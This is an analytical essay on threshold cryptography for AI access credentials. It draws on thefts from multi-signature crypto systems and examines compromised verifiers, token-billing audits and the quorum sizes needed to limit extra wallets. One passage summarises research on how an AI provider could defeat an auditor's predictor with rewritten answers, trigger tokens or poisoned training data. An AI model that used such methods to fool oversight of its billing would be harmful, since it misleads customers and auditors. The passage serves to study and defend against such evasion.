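According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind or got stuck. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight, which would have stopped this attack but also lets two stuck validators halt all withdrawals. If each validator is out of action 5% of the time, this would happen about 7% of the time. Sky Mavis initially blamed the small number of validators, which seems only partly right. Extra validators help if other organisations run them, but if Sky Mavis had run them, the attacker might well have reached them through the same employee's access.

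In July 2026 an attacker obtained the keys of five of the seven validators that guarded AFX Bridge, which moves funds for a trading platform. According to Halborn, a security company, those five had 7,142 of the 10,000 votes, and 6,667 were enough to approve a transaction. A two-thirds threshold gives less protection if validators keep their keys in the same place, because five keys are then much easier to steal.

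### Honest signers who approved the wrong thing

An attacker who can fool the people who hold the keys doesn't need to steal them. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large part of its funds in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how attackers got around this requirement. The signers used a website run by a company called Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code, which continued to work normally for everyone else. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the code substituted a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. It then restored the original details before passing the request to the other signers.

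Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used this same website. Six signers would probably have approved the transaction as three did, unless one had checked it by other means. Rivas and colleagues note that a signer's hardware device could have displayed the altered transaction, but in a form that people cannot easily read. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean state.

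Authorities that issue AI credentials would face a similar problem when they check whether an applicant is entitled to one. If ten developers all rely on the same vendor's background check, an applicant could obtain all ten signatures with one forged report, even if every developer followed its own rules.

The attack on Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, shows why approvals should expire. BlockSec (2026) found that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two of five signers to approve malicious transactions in advance. Approvals on Solana normally expire quickly, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps them valid indefinitely. The attacker prepared for weeks and carried out the theft on April 1, 2026, in what the company called a "rapid takeover" of its administrative powers (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If approvals expire, an attacker has to deceive enough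 signers within the same short period.

### One flaw in every authority's software

THORChain is a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, and its validators hold shares of the keys to several vaults. Anyone who puts up enough money can become a validator. In May 2026 one new validator emptied a vault alone, although the design required a group of validators to sign.

Under the signing protocol that THORChain used, each validator was supposed to supply an encryption key built from the product of two large primes, and the validators then computed on each other's encrypted values. THORChain explains that the attacker, a new validator, used several smaller primes instead, and the software did not detect it. This was dangerous because the software also checked two halves of a proof separately, which let the attacker submit values of their own choosing, and hid other validators' secrets with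 random numbers that were too small. The attacker deliberately made the signing process fail 864 times over two and a half days. Each failure leaked a little of another validator's share, until the attacker had the whole key and could sign alone.

THORChain had inherited this software from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which had fixed all three weaknesses in its own version by 2024. THORChain still ran an older version because its security team had assessed each weakness separately and judged it harmless.

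Chainflip, another exchange network, had a much higher threshold. Molly White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that a signature required 100 of its 150 validators. In November 2026 somebody registered as a new validator, which was enough for the existing validators to accept network connections from the account. Chainflip's preliminary explanation, in its *Incident Report* (2026), is that the attacker exploited a flaw in a networking library, ran code on the validators' machines and copied the key shares stored there. The first theft came less than 20 hours after the registration.

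If each of the 150 validators had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of 100 being compromised would be less than one in 10⁹⁰. An attacker who can use the same flaw on every machine has a far higher chance of success, because the compromises are no longer independent.

Chainflip replaced its keys every three days, and THORChain also replaced its vault keys regularly, ideally after three days. Regular replacement protects against a thief who collects shares slowly, but a thief with one technique that works on every validator can collect enough shares before the next replacement.

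In September 2026 an attacker took bitcoin from Liquid, a Bitcoin-based network built by the company Blockstream, without stealing a key. Fifteen signers guard the network's bitcoin, and 11 have to approve a withdrawal. Liquid hides the amounts of payments, so its software requires a cryptographic proof that no amount is negative. Without this proof, someone with 10 coins could split them into −4,000 and 4,010 and abandon the negative part. Checking these proofs is slow, so the software saved the results for reuse (Narula, 2026). CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* traces the theft to a mistake in how the software labelled these results, which let two different inputs share one saved result. The attacker used this mistake to create about 4,000 Liquid coins from nothing and exchanged them for real bitcoin. The signers correctly confirmed that the attacker had given up the right number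 of Liquid coins and approved the withdrawal.

Narula writes that even 10,000 or 100,000 signers would not have meaningfully helped. A proof that nobody can forge a signature doesn't cover this case, because every signature was genuine. The attackers later returned about 3,400 bitcoin, but TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that about $47 million is still missing.

| Theft | Signatures required | What the attacker needed | Amount taken | Source |
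|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | Access to one company's systems | 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in digital dollars | Ronin |
| Bybit, February 2025 | At least 3 | One developer's computer at Safe | About $1.5 billion | FBI |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | Two deceived signers | About $285 million | BlockSec |
| THORChain, May 2026 | A group of the vault's validators | One malicious validator | About $10.7 million | THORChain |
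| AFX Bridge, July 2026 | Two thirds of the votes | Five of seven keys | $24 million | Halborn |
| Liquid, September 2026 | 11 of 15 | A software flaw and no keys | About $319 million, mostly returned | TRM Labs |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 | A flaw in one networking library | About $12.6 million | Chainflip |

We can't calculate a failure rate from this list, because failed attacks, such as the theft of two keys out of five, don't make the news. Even so, Drift is the only case in which the attacker clearly had to defeat the required number of people, which was two. Some of the weaknesses are more likely than others to carry over to AI. THORChain and Chainflip let strangers register as validators, which a group of AI developers presumably would not do. But the developers could easily end up using the same software or the same approval website, or forgetting to revoke a permission.

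### What AI developers would have in common

Suppose five AI developers each run an authority, and any three can issue a credential. The developers could still share quite a lot, even though they are competitors and so look more independent than Ronin's validators.

The authorities may rent servers from the same cloud company, where an intruder with administrator access could reach several key shares. Even if they use different clouds, they may keep the shares in the protected memory of the same type of processor, and a flaw in that processor would expose all the shares. Many companies also use an outside identity provider for staff logins. If several authorities share a provider, someone who takes it over could log in as the responsible employee at each of them.

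Software is the most likely common cause, given the experience of THORChain, Liquid and Chainflip. Few people write threshold cryptography, so the developers would be tempted to use one well-known library. AI coding agents could create a similar problem less visibly. If several developers ask the same model to write their authority software from the same specification, they may get programs that look different but contain the same mistake. The same model might also overlook that mistake each time it reviews one of the programs.

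A shared jurisdiction is harder to avoid. If three of the five developers are American, a US court or agency with the legal power could order all three to approve or refuse a credential. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the scheme. A regulator may want that power, while a foreign customer may have joined because no single government was supposed to have it. Developers could also collude to break the rules, which is a separate problem from one outsider compromising several of them.

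A reviewer can check a proposed group by listing everything the authorities depend on and counting how many depend on each item. Anything that can compromise t of the n authorities can issue credentials by itself, even though the rule requires t signatures. Anything whose failure can stop n − t + 1 of them can block issuance. With three of five, both numbers are three. With four of five, they are four and two, so a cloud company that hosts three authorities could not issue credentials by itself, but an outage there would stop all issuance.

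A count of independent authorities should take into account any permissions they have given each other. Axie DAO was formally independent of Sky Mavis, but an old permission connected them, and an organisation chart would not have shown it.

### Whether AI makes joint failures more likely

Better attack tools can remove much of a quorum's advantage by making every authority easier to compromise, even if the authorities share nothing. If each authority's risk of compromise doubles from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least three of five are independently compromised rises about sevenfold, from 0.12% to 0.86%. If each authority's risk is 20%, that chance is 5.8%.

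AI might also make common causes of failure more frequent by making flaws in shared software easier to find. After the THORChain theft, Charles Guillemet, the technology chief at the wallet maker Ledger, warned that AI-assisted bug finding could make such systems easier to compromise (Yellow, *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit*).

THORChain's experience is mixed evidence about how much AI helps attackers. Its security team tried to reproduce the attack with the most advanced AI models available. The team already knew where to look and had the compromised key shares, but the work still took two cryptographers working around the clock alongside the models. This suggests that in mid-2026 an amateur could not have carried out the attack with a simple prompt. That is weak reassurance, because stronger models have come out since, and because an attacker with cryptographic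 training could use them too. The attack combined three weaknesses that experts had dismissed individually. Binance had published its fixes for all three, so anyone could compare its version with THORChain's. Searching such differences for dangerous combinations is tedious for people and seems well suited to AI agents.

Defenders can run the same searches before they release the software, but they also have to deal with the results. THORChain paused its bug bounty programme in March 2026, six weeks before the theft, because low-quality AI-generated reports were taking up too much of its security team's time.

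Simultaneous compromise is probably becoming more likely for authorities that run the same code and install fixes late. This is less clear for authorities that run different code, since an attacker with AI tools would still have to find several flaws and use them all before anyone reacted.

### Making the authorities different

Designers can avoid some common causes of failure, and two of the thefts show that using different software or signature schemes can help. The attack on THORChain did not work on Solana and other blockchains that use a different signature scheme. At Liquid, an attempt to fix something else had apparently introduced the flaw, and some nodes were still running older software without it. Those nodes rejected the false coins, and the network split in two. The bitcoin was still stolen because enough signers had the newer version, but with a more even mix the attacker might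 not have found 11 signers running it.

The two cases also show that a system can lose money by running either old software, as THORChain did, or new software, as Liquid did. An authority can't know in advance whether updating or waiting will be the mistake, so there is some value in having authorities that don't all update on the same day.

In the earlier example, all five authorities shared one library with a 1% chance of failing, and the chance of forgery was 1.1%. If two authorities use one library, two use another and the fifth uses a third, a flaw in one library gives the attacker at most two authorities. The chance of forgery then falls to about 0.44%, assuming each library has its own 1% chance of failing. With five different libraries, it falls to about 0.19%.

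Those figures generously assume that the libraries are equally good and that their flaws are unrelated. A little-used library may have had less scrutiny than a popular one, and different designs can contain the same error. *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes a weakness in distributed key generation that was present in software for four different signing protocols. One malicious participant could secretly raise the number of shares needed to use the key, so that the usual quorum would produce invalid signatures. In the earlier example, this participant contributes a curve instead of a line, and two points no longer determine the result.

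Companies that issue web certificates already have to build some independence into their checks. Before issuing a certificate, a company checks that the applicant controls the website, for instance by looking for a particular file there. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the company can fake the result. Since September 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, has required companies to repeat the check from several places at least 500 kilometres apart, and to refuse the certificate if too many of the checks disagree. These places may not share a cache of internet addresses, because an attacker who corrupted it could fool them all. The rule would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who was already inside the signing company, but it is a good model for checking entitlements. A similar rule could require each AI developer to gather its own evidence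 about an applicant, rather than accept a copy from the first developer that approved them.

Authorities that share one threshold key can use different clouds, processors and programs, but their shares all depend on the same mathematical system, and an attacker who breaks that system doesn't need any shares. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that researchers at the Ethereum Foundation have warned that BN254, an elliptic curve that supports the pairings used by BLS and Pointcheval-Sanders signatures, "should now be treated as insecure". The researchers did not explain the weakness. Threshold schemes can use other curves, but all the authorities in a scheme have to use the same one.

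Authorities with independent keys can use different signature schemes, so that breaking one scheme doesn't compromise them all. THORChain is considering a version of this for its vaults. Every transaction would need two signatures made with different kinds of cryptography, and an attacker would have to break both. AI credentials that worked this way would lose the single compact signature, and would also lose blindness unless both schemes provided it separately. The verifier would also need code to check each kind of signature, and that code could have flaws.

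## What one compromised verifier can do

However independent the authorities are, they control only which credentials exist, while the verifier controls the service itself. An intruder, a dishonest employee or one of the company's own managers who takes over a developer's server can therefore do harm that a quorum of issuers never sees.

The table lists six things a compromised verifier might do. It assumes that fewer than t authorities are corrupt.

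| What the verifier does | What a quorum of issuers does about it | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the issuing key and makes credentials | Nothing, if the verifier holds the whole key | Public verification |
| Serves someone who has no valid credential | Nothing | Test customers, attested hardware |
| Ignores or hides spent serial numbers | Detects reuse only among payments the verifier reports | Test customers, signed receipts |
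| Misstates how much a customer used | Nothing | Flat prices, audits, attested hardware |
| Tries to identify customers | Nothing | Blind issuance, zero-knowledge proofs, anonymous networks |
| Deposits one payment twice | Any honest authority can detect it | A single honest bank could detect it too |

### Stealing the power to issue

Whether a verifier can forge credentials depends on the key it uses to check them. In the Anonymous Credit Tokens draft by Schlesinger and Katz, one company issues the credits and accepts them, and it uses the same secret key for both jobs. A token is a signature on four numbers, which include the customer's balance and a nullifier (this draft's name for a serial number). The company combines the four numbers into one group element M, picks a random number e, and computes

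A = M / (e + sk),

where sk is its secret key. The token is valid if A × (e + sk) gives M again. Anyone who wants to check this directly has to multiply by sk.

Suppose that sk is 4, e is 3 and M is 5, with all arithmetic modulo 11. The inverse of sk + e = 7 is 8, so A is 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 7. The server checks the token by multiplying A by sk + e, and 7 × 7 = 49 leaves 5, which is M. A thief who has copied sk from the server can pick a different M, say 9, for a token with a bigger balance. The thief computes A as 9 × 8 = 72, which leaves 6, and the server will accept the token because 6 × 7 = 42 leaves 9. In the real protocol the customer disguises A and proves the rest in zero knowledge, but the server still multiplies by sk.

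Pairings would let a server check the same equation with a public key, but Schlesinger and Katz avoid them because pairings are slow. Their server also needs the secret key to give change. In their example, Alice buys 1,000 credits and makes a call that costs 50. The server checks her token, records its nullifier and signs a new token for the remaining 950. Even with public verification, the server would still need the key to sign a new token after every call. A group of authorities could sign the change instead, but then a quorum of them would have to respond to every query. The compact e-cash scheme avoids this problem because its providers never give change.

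Keyed verification is a reasonable choice for a company that sells credits for its own service. An intruder who controls the server can already get free answers by switching off the check, so being able to forge credits adds little at first. But forged credits keep working after the company has removed the intruder, until it replaces the key. Even then, the company bears most of the loss from its own carelessness. If ten developers accepted the same credits and each kept a copy of the key, an intruder who broke into the most careless one could forge credits that all ten would accept. A March 2026 revision of the draft by Schlesinger and Katz, with a third author from Cloudflare, still uses keyed verification.

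Providers in the threshold e-cash scheme by Rial and Piotrowska check payments with a public key, so a thief who copies everything on a provider's server still cannot make a coin. This protection does not require a quorum, since a single bank can offer it too. Rial and Piotrowska point out that their security definition also covers schemes without threshold issuance if n and t are both set to 1.

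To see what each part contributes, suppose that 20 developers' servers verify credentials, and that each server and each issuing organisation independently has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. These are the chances that somebody gains the power to forge credentials during the year:

| | Keyed verification | Public verification |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 66% | 5% |
| Any three of five authorities | 64% | 0.12% |

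With keyed verification, splitting the issuing key among five authorities adds almost no protection, because 20 complete copies of the key remain on the servers. Switching to public verification removes most of the risk even with one issuer, and a quorum then removes most of the rest. A group of developers with limited time should therefore remove the key from the servers before recruiting authorities.

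### A stolen key and a careless check

Logging in to an online service is much like presenting a credential. An identity service signs a token stating who the user is, and a mail server checks the signature with a public key. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, used forged tokens to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, found that both the issuer and the verifier had failed.

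The issuer's failure was the loss of a consumer-account signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after one replacement contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted its staff to the age of the keys still in use.

The verifier, a mail system for businesses and governments, should have rejected any consumer key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it accepted one. In 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place, for applications that served both kinds of customer. It also supplied a library that checked whether a signature was mathematically valid, but not whether the key was the right one for the account. When the mail system started using the combined list in 2022,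 its developers assumed that the library made both checks and did not add the missing one.

Splitting Microsoft's enterprise key among ten authorities would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers never needed that key. Splitting the consumer key might have stopped them if they stole it from one machine, but nobody has established how they got it. Microsoft first suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, but in March 2024 it added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key.

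The forged tokens carried a valid signature, so the mail system accepted them. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from that department. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs to all customers at no extra charge.

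Two years later the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a fault that didn't require a stolen key. *One Token to rule them all* describes how Microsoft's internal services used an undocumented kind of token to act on behalf of users. Mollema requested one for a test organisation. An old Microsoft interface didn't check which organisation the token came from, so the token would have given its holder full administrator powers over almost any other customer's account system. The Stack reports that Microsoft fixed the fault within three days, and that an intruder's activity would have left no logs at the victim organisation. A quorum would have signed this token like any other, because Microsoft's systems had issued it in the normal way.

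Developers who share AI credentials could easily repeat these mistakes. A valid signature proves that the authorities approved something, but the server must still check which model they approved, for which customer and until when. Chaum's method of using one key for one-dollar coins and another for five-dollar coins would be risky here. If the authorities used one key for ordinary models and another for restricted ones, a server that accepted either key for either purpose would have the same problem as Microsoft.

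### Hiding a spent coin, or depositing it twice

A server that accepts spendable credentials has to look up each serial number and record it. Schlesinger and Katz require it to do both in a single database transaction. Otherwise, a customer could send the same token twice at once, and both copies could pass the lookup before the server recorded either. They also recommend an append-only log, which doesn't allow deletions. This makes it harder for an intruder to erase a serial number so that an accomplice can reuse the token, but the intruder can still stop the server from recording the number in the first place.

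Suppose Alice spends the same e-cash coin at two developers, and both deposit their payments. The authorities see the repeated serial number and use the tags to identify her. If one of the developers is her accomplice and never deposits its payment, the authorities see only one ordinary use. Keeping more copies of the record would not reveal the second use, because the record contains only what the developers report.

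The accomplice gives up the money it would have received for the coin. That loss is a deterrent when a coin is worth a dollar, but much less of one when the coin is a permit, such as one of a customer's hundred monthly uses of a restricted model. Nobody pays the developer for handing in permits unless the scheme's designers arrange it.

A provider that tries to deposit a payment twice has to go through the authorities, who can recognise the payment details from the first deposit. A quorum helps a little here. Every authority reads the bulletin board and can run the checks itself, so one honest authority is enough to notice. With a single bank, a corrupt official could overlook the repeat and pay out anyway. To get the full benefit, the group also has to require several authorities to approve payouts, which is a separate rule from the one for issuing coins.

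### How ZK API Usage Credits work

*ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, February 2026) proposes a way to pay for AI queries anonymously when the price of an answer isn't known in advance. It relies on a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and follows fixed rules. A developer has since posted a demonstration of most of the proposal, but without the anonymous rate limits and penalties.

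The user picks a secret key k and pays a deposit D into the contract, which adds a hash of k to a public list. Each query then uses the next ticket number i, starting from 0. The server sets a maximum price C_max per query, and after answering it signs a refund for the difference between that and the actual cost. The user keeps the refunds, whose total is R. With each query the user sends a zero-knowledge proof that the hash of k is on the list, that the server signed the refunds, and that

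(i + 1) × C_max ≤ D + R.

This is the solvency condition. It ensures that the user could pay the maximum cost of every query so far, including the new one, minus any refunds.

Suppose the deposit is $20 and the maximum price is $5. Before any refunds, the user can submit tickets 0 to 3. If each query costs $1, the server refunds $4 each time, which lets the user submit more tickets. After 15 queries, the refunds R total $60, and ticket 15 is just allowed because 16 × 5 = 20 + 60. The user then has $4 left, which is less than the $5 needed for another ticket.

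To stop people using a ticket twice, the user computes a slope a by hashing k and i together, and sends the server a hash of a, which serves as the nullifier. The user also hashes the query to get a number x and sends one point on a line:

y = k + a × x.

Two different queries with the same ticket give the same nullifier and two points on the same line. Anyone with both points can calculate the offender's secret key and use it to claim the deposit. Two double-spending tags in the e-cash scheme allow the same kind of calculation, but it gives only the offender's public key.

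Two people raised a problem with this penalty in the online discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*. In one example, a deposit pays for 100 queries and the provider collects its money after every ten. A user could make nine queries, deliberately break the rule, and race the provider to claim the deposit. One of the two suggested locking the deposit for a while after such a claim to give the provider time to present its bills.

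The user also puts up a second sum S, the policy stake, which the server can destroy but not keep if the user asks for something forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. Crapis and Buterin chose this so that a provider would not profit from false accusations, and the contract records each penalty publicly so that outsiders can see how often penalties occur. The arrangement is sensible for an honest but greedy provider, but an intruder who wants to hurt the provider's customers doesn't need a profit and could destroy their stakes until somebody noticed. The proposal also doesn't explain how the contract can use a nullifier to work out whose stake to destroy when the nullifier is supposed to hide that.

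In this design the contract acts as the issuer and the server as the verifier. The server checks deposits against a public list, so a thief who breaks into it can't invent a deposit. But the server, which faces the public, also holds the key that signs refunds, and the solvency condition counts refunds as money. The refund key is therefore in effect a second issuing key. A thief who had it could sign a refund of a million dollars and keep querying on a $20 deposit. The proof could limit each refund to C_max, but a thief who signed the maximum every time would still get every answer free.

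### Misstating the bill

Most dishonest providers would rather overcharge than undercharge. In the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, omarespejel objected that only the server reports what a query cost, and that an anonymous user can't dispute the figure without giving up anonymity. In the example above, a server that claimed every query cost $5 would exhaust the $20 deposit after four queries instead of 16, and the blockchain would have no record of the overcharge.

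omarespejel, who used to work as a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested flat prices. The user would choose a maximum answer length from a short menu, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and pay for all of it. That leaves nothing to misreport and no refunds to sign. By omarespejel's estimate, it would cost users 20% to 40% more because of the unused length.

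Crapis replied with a revised version that does not need fixed lengths. The server adds each refund to an encrypted running total and signs the new total, so the user no longer has to keep a growing number of refund tickets. This simplifies the proof, but the server still decides the size of each refund. A later participant, who seems to speak for the proposal, thought the estimate of 20% to 40% was far too low. They had to reserve more than $5 for queries that cost about a cent on average, because a model may need 100 tokens for one problem and 100,000 for another. Flat prices therefore suit translations and short chats much better than long research tasks.

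Ordinary customers can't easily check their bills either, so anonymity is not the root of the problem. A model can split the same text into tokens in several ways. It might produce "wonderful" as one token or as "wonder" and "ful", and the customer sees the same word either way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives a provider a financial reason to report the split with more tokens. If the provider has to reveal how the model generated the text, it is hard to cheat in the most profitable way, but the researchers found a practical method that still overcharged users significantly without arousing suspicion. Charging by the character removes the incentive, because the customer can count characters.

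An outside auditor can catch some of this. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for an auditor who has access to the model. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for a given text and compares this with the number the provider reports. About 70 queries were enough to reliably identify a dishonest provider.

Models that reason before they answer are harder to audit, because providers often bill for reasoning they keep hidden. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined PALACE, an auditing method that predicts the length of the hidden reasoning. A provider could raise the prediction by rewriting its answers, inserting trigger tokens, or poisoning the data the auditor uses to train the predictor. The paper concludes that auditors can't rely on evidence the provider controls, and that the token count has to come from hardware the provider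 can't tamper with.

The provider may also misstate what it delivered. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some resellers send a customer's queries to a cheaper model than the one the customer selected. A valid coin and a correct token count would not reveal this.

None of this changes if three authorities issue the credits instead of one. They know how many credits they gave Alice, but they don't see her queries.

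### Identifying customers

Blind issuance and zero-knowledge proofs prevent a verifier from using the credential itself to identify a customer. Rial and Piotrowska require that their e-cash scheme keep payments unlinkable to withdrawals even if authorities and providers pool their records. A single bank can offer this too, so again the protection doesn't come from the quorum. Their proof assumes that the payment travels over a channel that hides the sender. On the ordinary internet, the server sees the customer's IP address unless the customer uses an anonymous network.

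A dishonest issuer could also track customers who use Anonymous Credit Tokens. Every token has a context value, such as the month or the service, which the server sees and which carries over to each token given as change. An issuer that secretly gave Alice her own value could follow all her purchases. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require services that want full privacy to use the same value for all customers in the same context. To confirm this, Alice would have to compare her token's value with other people's or with one the company had published.

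omarespejel pointed out that an AI server also learns a good deal from running the query. It sees how long the answer is, how quickly the first token appears and how long the rest takes, and over many queries these measurements may be enough to group together those from the same user. One example comes from vLLM, a popular program for running language models, which saved work by reusing its calculations when two queries began with the same text. The second query then ran faster. From this difference alone, an observer could tell almost perfectly whether two queries shared their first eight tokens. The developers have fixed that flaw, but any server that shares a cache between users may have a similar one.

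The participant who defended variable prices accepted most of this and assumed an even worse case, in which the server merely forwards queries to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that the user can't trust at all. They recommended mixnets, networks that shuffle and delay messages, and a small model on the user's own computer to remove identifying details from each query. Some queries would still identify their author. But if the provider linked 80% of a person's queries by content and timing, the other 20% could stay anonymous, whereas a normal account links them all.

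Small design errors can undo this protection. In the first draft of the revised version, the user sent the encrypted refund total back to the server exactly as the server had signed it. The server could recognise its signature from the previous query and so link each user's successive queries. A critic demonstrated this with a short simulation, and Crapis and Buterin changed the protocol so that the user disguises the total each time.

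### Why a provider might not check

The easiest attack for a compromised verifier is to answer queries without a credential. The model can run without a valid coin, and the check is only a few lines of code in front of it. Rial and Piotrowska prove that providers can't deposit more coins than users withdrew, but a developer that answers a thousand queries without coins and deposits nothing doesn't violate this guarantee.

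A compromised verifier is more worrying than a comparison with money suggests, because those who check payments are protecting themselves. A shop that accepts a bad coin loses its own goods, and a company that sells prepaid AI credits loses computing time on every unpaid answer.

A limit on access or computing power protects people outside the transaction, such as the possible victims of a cyberattack. One participant in the discussion of ZK API Usage Credits remarked that most providers will happily accept spam as long as someone pays for it. A provider may be just as willing to accept paid queries beyond an agreed limit.

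Suppose a developer could make a profit of $100,000 by serving a customer who failed the vetting. If inspectors catch one such sale in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 million for these sales to lose money on average. Developers have other reasons to behave well, including their reputation, the threat of lawsuits and, in many cases, a sincere wish to prevent disasters. Those reasons may be weakest at a company that is short of money, and the least strict developer that accepts a shared credential limits how much protection it provides.

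Customers are also more likely to report overcharging than under-enforcement. A customer who pays too much wants the overcharging exposed and may help an auditor, whereas a customer who gets forbidden access and the developer that sold it both want the arrangement to continue. The research on token counts is encouraging about detecting overcharging, but its methods need a victim, or someone posing as one, who can compare the bill with the service.

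### Checking the verifier

Test customers are probably the cheapest remedy. An inspector can request service with an expired credential, a spent one or none, and check whether the server refuses. If a faulty server wrongly accepts 5% of such requests, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of exposing it. The inspector can also spend a valid coin and check whether its serial number appears in the shared record. Blind issuance helps because the developer can't tell the inspector's coin from anyone else's, and so can't behave well only during inspections. A test like this might have caught Microsoft's missing check. It would not catch a developer that makes an exception for one favoured customer, who identifies themselves with a password the inspector doesn't have.

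The other developers in a group would make natural inspectors, since they lose business to a lax competitor, but for the same reason they might be tempted to invent violations. Accusations would be easier to judge if the server signed a receipt after each query, stating the coin's serial number, the model and the amount charged. If the serial number never reached the shared record, the inspector could use the receipt to prove that the developer had withheld it, because the developer could not plausibly deny its own signature. Receipts also help honest customers who were overcharged, although an anonymous customer may have to reveal a query to prove what it should have cost. They don't help against an accomplice, who will throw the receipt away or never ask for one.

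An inspector who suspects such an arrangement could instead compare the total computing time a developer used with the coins it deposited. Tax inspectors catch bars that hide sales in a similar way, by comparing the bottles a bar bought with the drinks it rang up. The comparison would be rough, because developers also use their machines for training and research, and because one answer can take hundreds of times as much computing as another. It might reveal a large hidden business, but it would miss a few dangerous queries.

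Adding verifiers lowers the risk if a query must pass all of them, and raises it if any one of them can grant access. If every query has to pass two checkpoints, each with an independent 5% risk of compromise, the chance that an intruder controls both is 0.25%. A second organisation could run one of the checkpoints, and would need to see only the credential, not the query. But if a customer can choose among 20 developers, each with the same independent risk and each able to grant access to a similarly dangerous model, the chance that at least one is compromised is 64%. A company that owns the machines behind the checkpoints can always connect a customer to them directly, so two checkpoints protect better against intruders than against the company.

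Attested hardware goes further, because the processor measures the program it is running and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can then confirm that a server is running the published version of the checking software and that the token counts come from that software. *Token Inflation* calls for this kind of evidence. With it, nobody can change the program unnoticed, provided that the published program is correct and nobody has extracted the processor's key.

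Attestation can show that a server runs the checking software, but it can't rule out a second server that doesn't. A developer that trained a model has its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and can load them onto another machine. Attestation is more convincing when the verifier hosts somebody else's model, because the model's owner can encrypt the weights and release the key only to processors that prove they are running the right program. The host then has no usable copy to run elsewhere. However, the host still physically possesses the processor and can attack it for as long as it likes, as can the owner of a chip that checks its own licence.

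## Keeping one count across several authorities

A customer can exceed a quota without forging anything or getting help from a dishonest verifier. Suppose Alice pays for one wallet of 100 coins, each good for one query with any of 20 developers. She is limited to 100 queries only if the authorities issue only one wallet for her payment and the developers accept each coin only once between them. Several organisations have to keep each count jointly, and either count can be wrong even if every signature is genuine.

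### Two wallets for one payment

Suppose any three of five authorities can together issue a wallet, and each keeps its own list of the payments it has already honoured. An honest authority signs only one wallet request per payment. Alice makes one payment but prepares two requests, each with a different secret number. She sends the first to authorities 1 and 2 and the second to authorities 3 and 4. Each request now has two of the three signatures it needs, and signatures on different requests cannot be combined. But authority 5 is corrupt and signs both, so Alice gets two wallets for one payment even though the other four authorities followed the rule.

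In general, f corrupt authorities can sign every request, so each wallet needs only t − f honest signatures. There are n − f honest authorities, and each signs once per entitlement. For f below t, the largest number of wallets Alice can get is therefore

⌊(n − f) / (t − f)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With three of five, one corrupt authority allows 4/2 = 2 wallets and two allow 3/1 = 3. The corrupt authorities still cannot make a wallet by themselves until there are three of them.

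| Authorities needed | Wallets if none are corrupt | One corrupt | Two corrupt | Three corrupt | Refusals that honest customers can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | No limit | No limit | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No limit | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No limit | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If any two of five authorities can issue a credential, Alice can send one request to authorities 1 and 2 and another to 3 and 4, without needing any of them to be corrupt.

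Under a three-of-five rule, extra wallets are a much more likely failure than forgery. With the 5% annual risk per authority used earlier, an attacker has a 0.12% chance of compromising the three authorities needed for forgery, but a 22.6% chance of compromising at least one, which is enough to double a customer's quota. Requiring four signatures lowers the risk of extra wallets to 0.12%, because a second wallet then requires three corrupt authorities.

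### Why the quorums have to overlap

Alice is limited to one wallet if (n − f)/(t − f) is less than 2, which rearranges to

2t − n > f.

Any two groups of t authorities, out of n in total, have at least 2t − n members in common. If a credential needs three of five authorities, two groups may share only one, which may be corrupt. If it needs four of five, they share at least three, so as long as no more than two authorities are corrupt, at least one honest authority receives both requests and refuses the second.

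An honest customer must also be able to get a wallet when the corrupt authorities refuse to answer, which requires t ≤ n − f. Together, the two conditions give n + f < 2t ≤ 2n − 2f, so n > 3f. Four authorities can tolerate one corrupt member, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three. Setting t = n − f satisfies both conditions whenever n > 3f.

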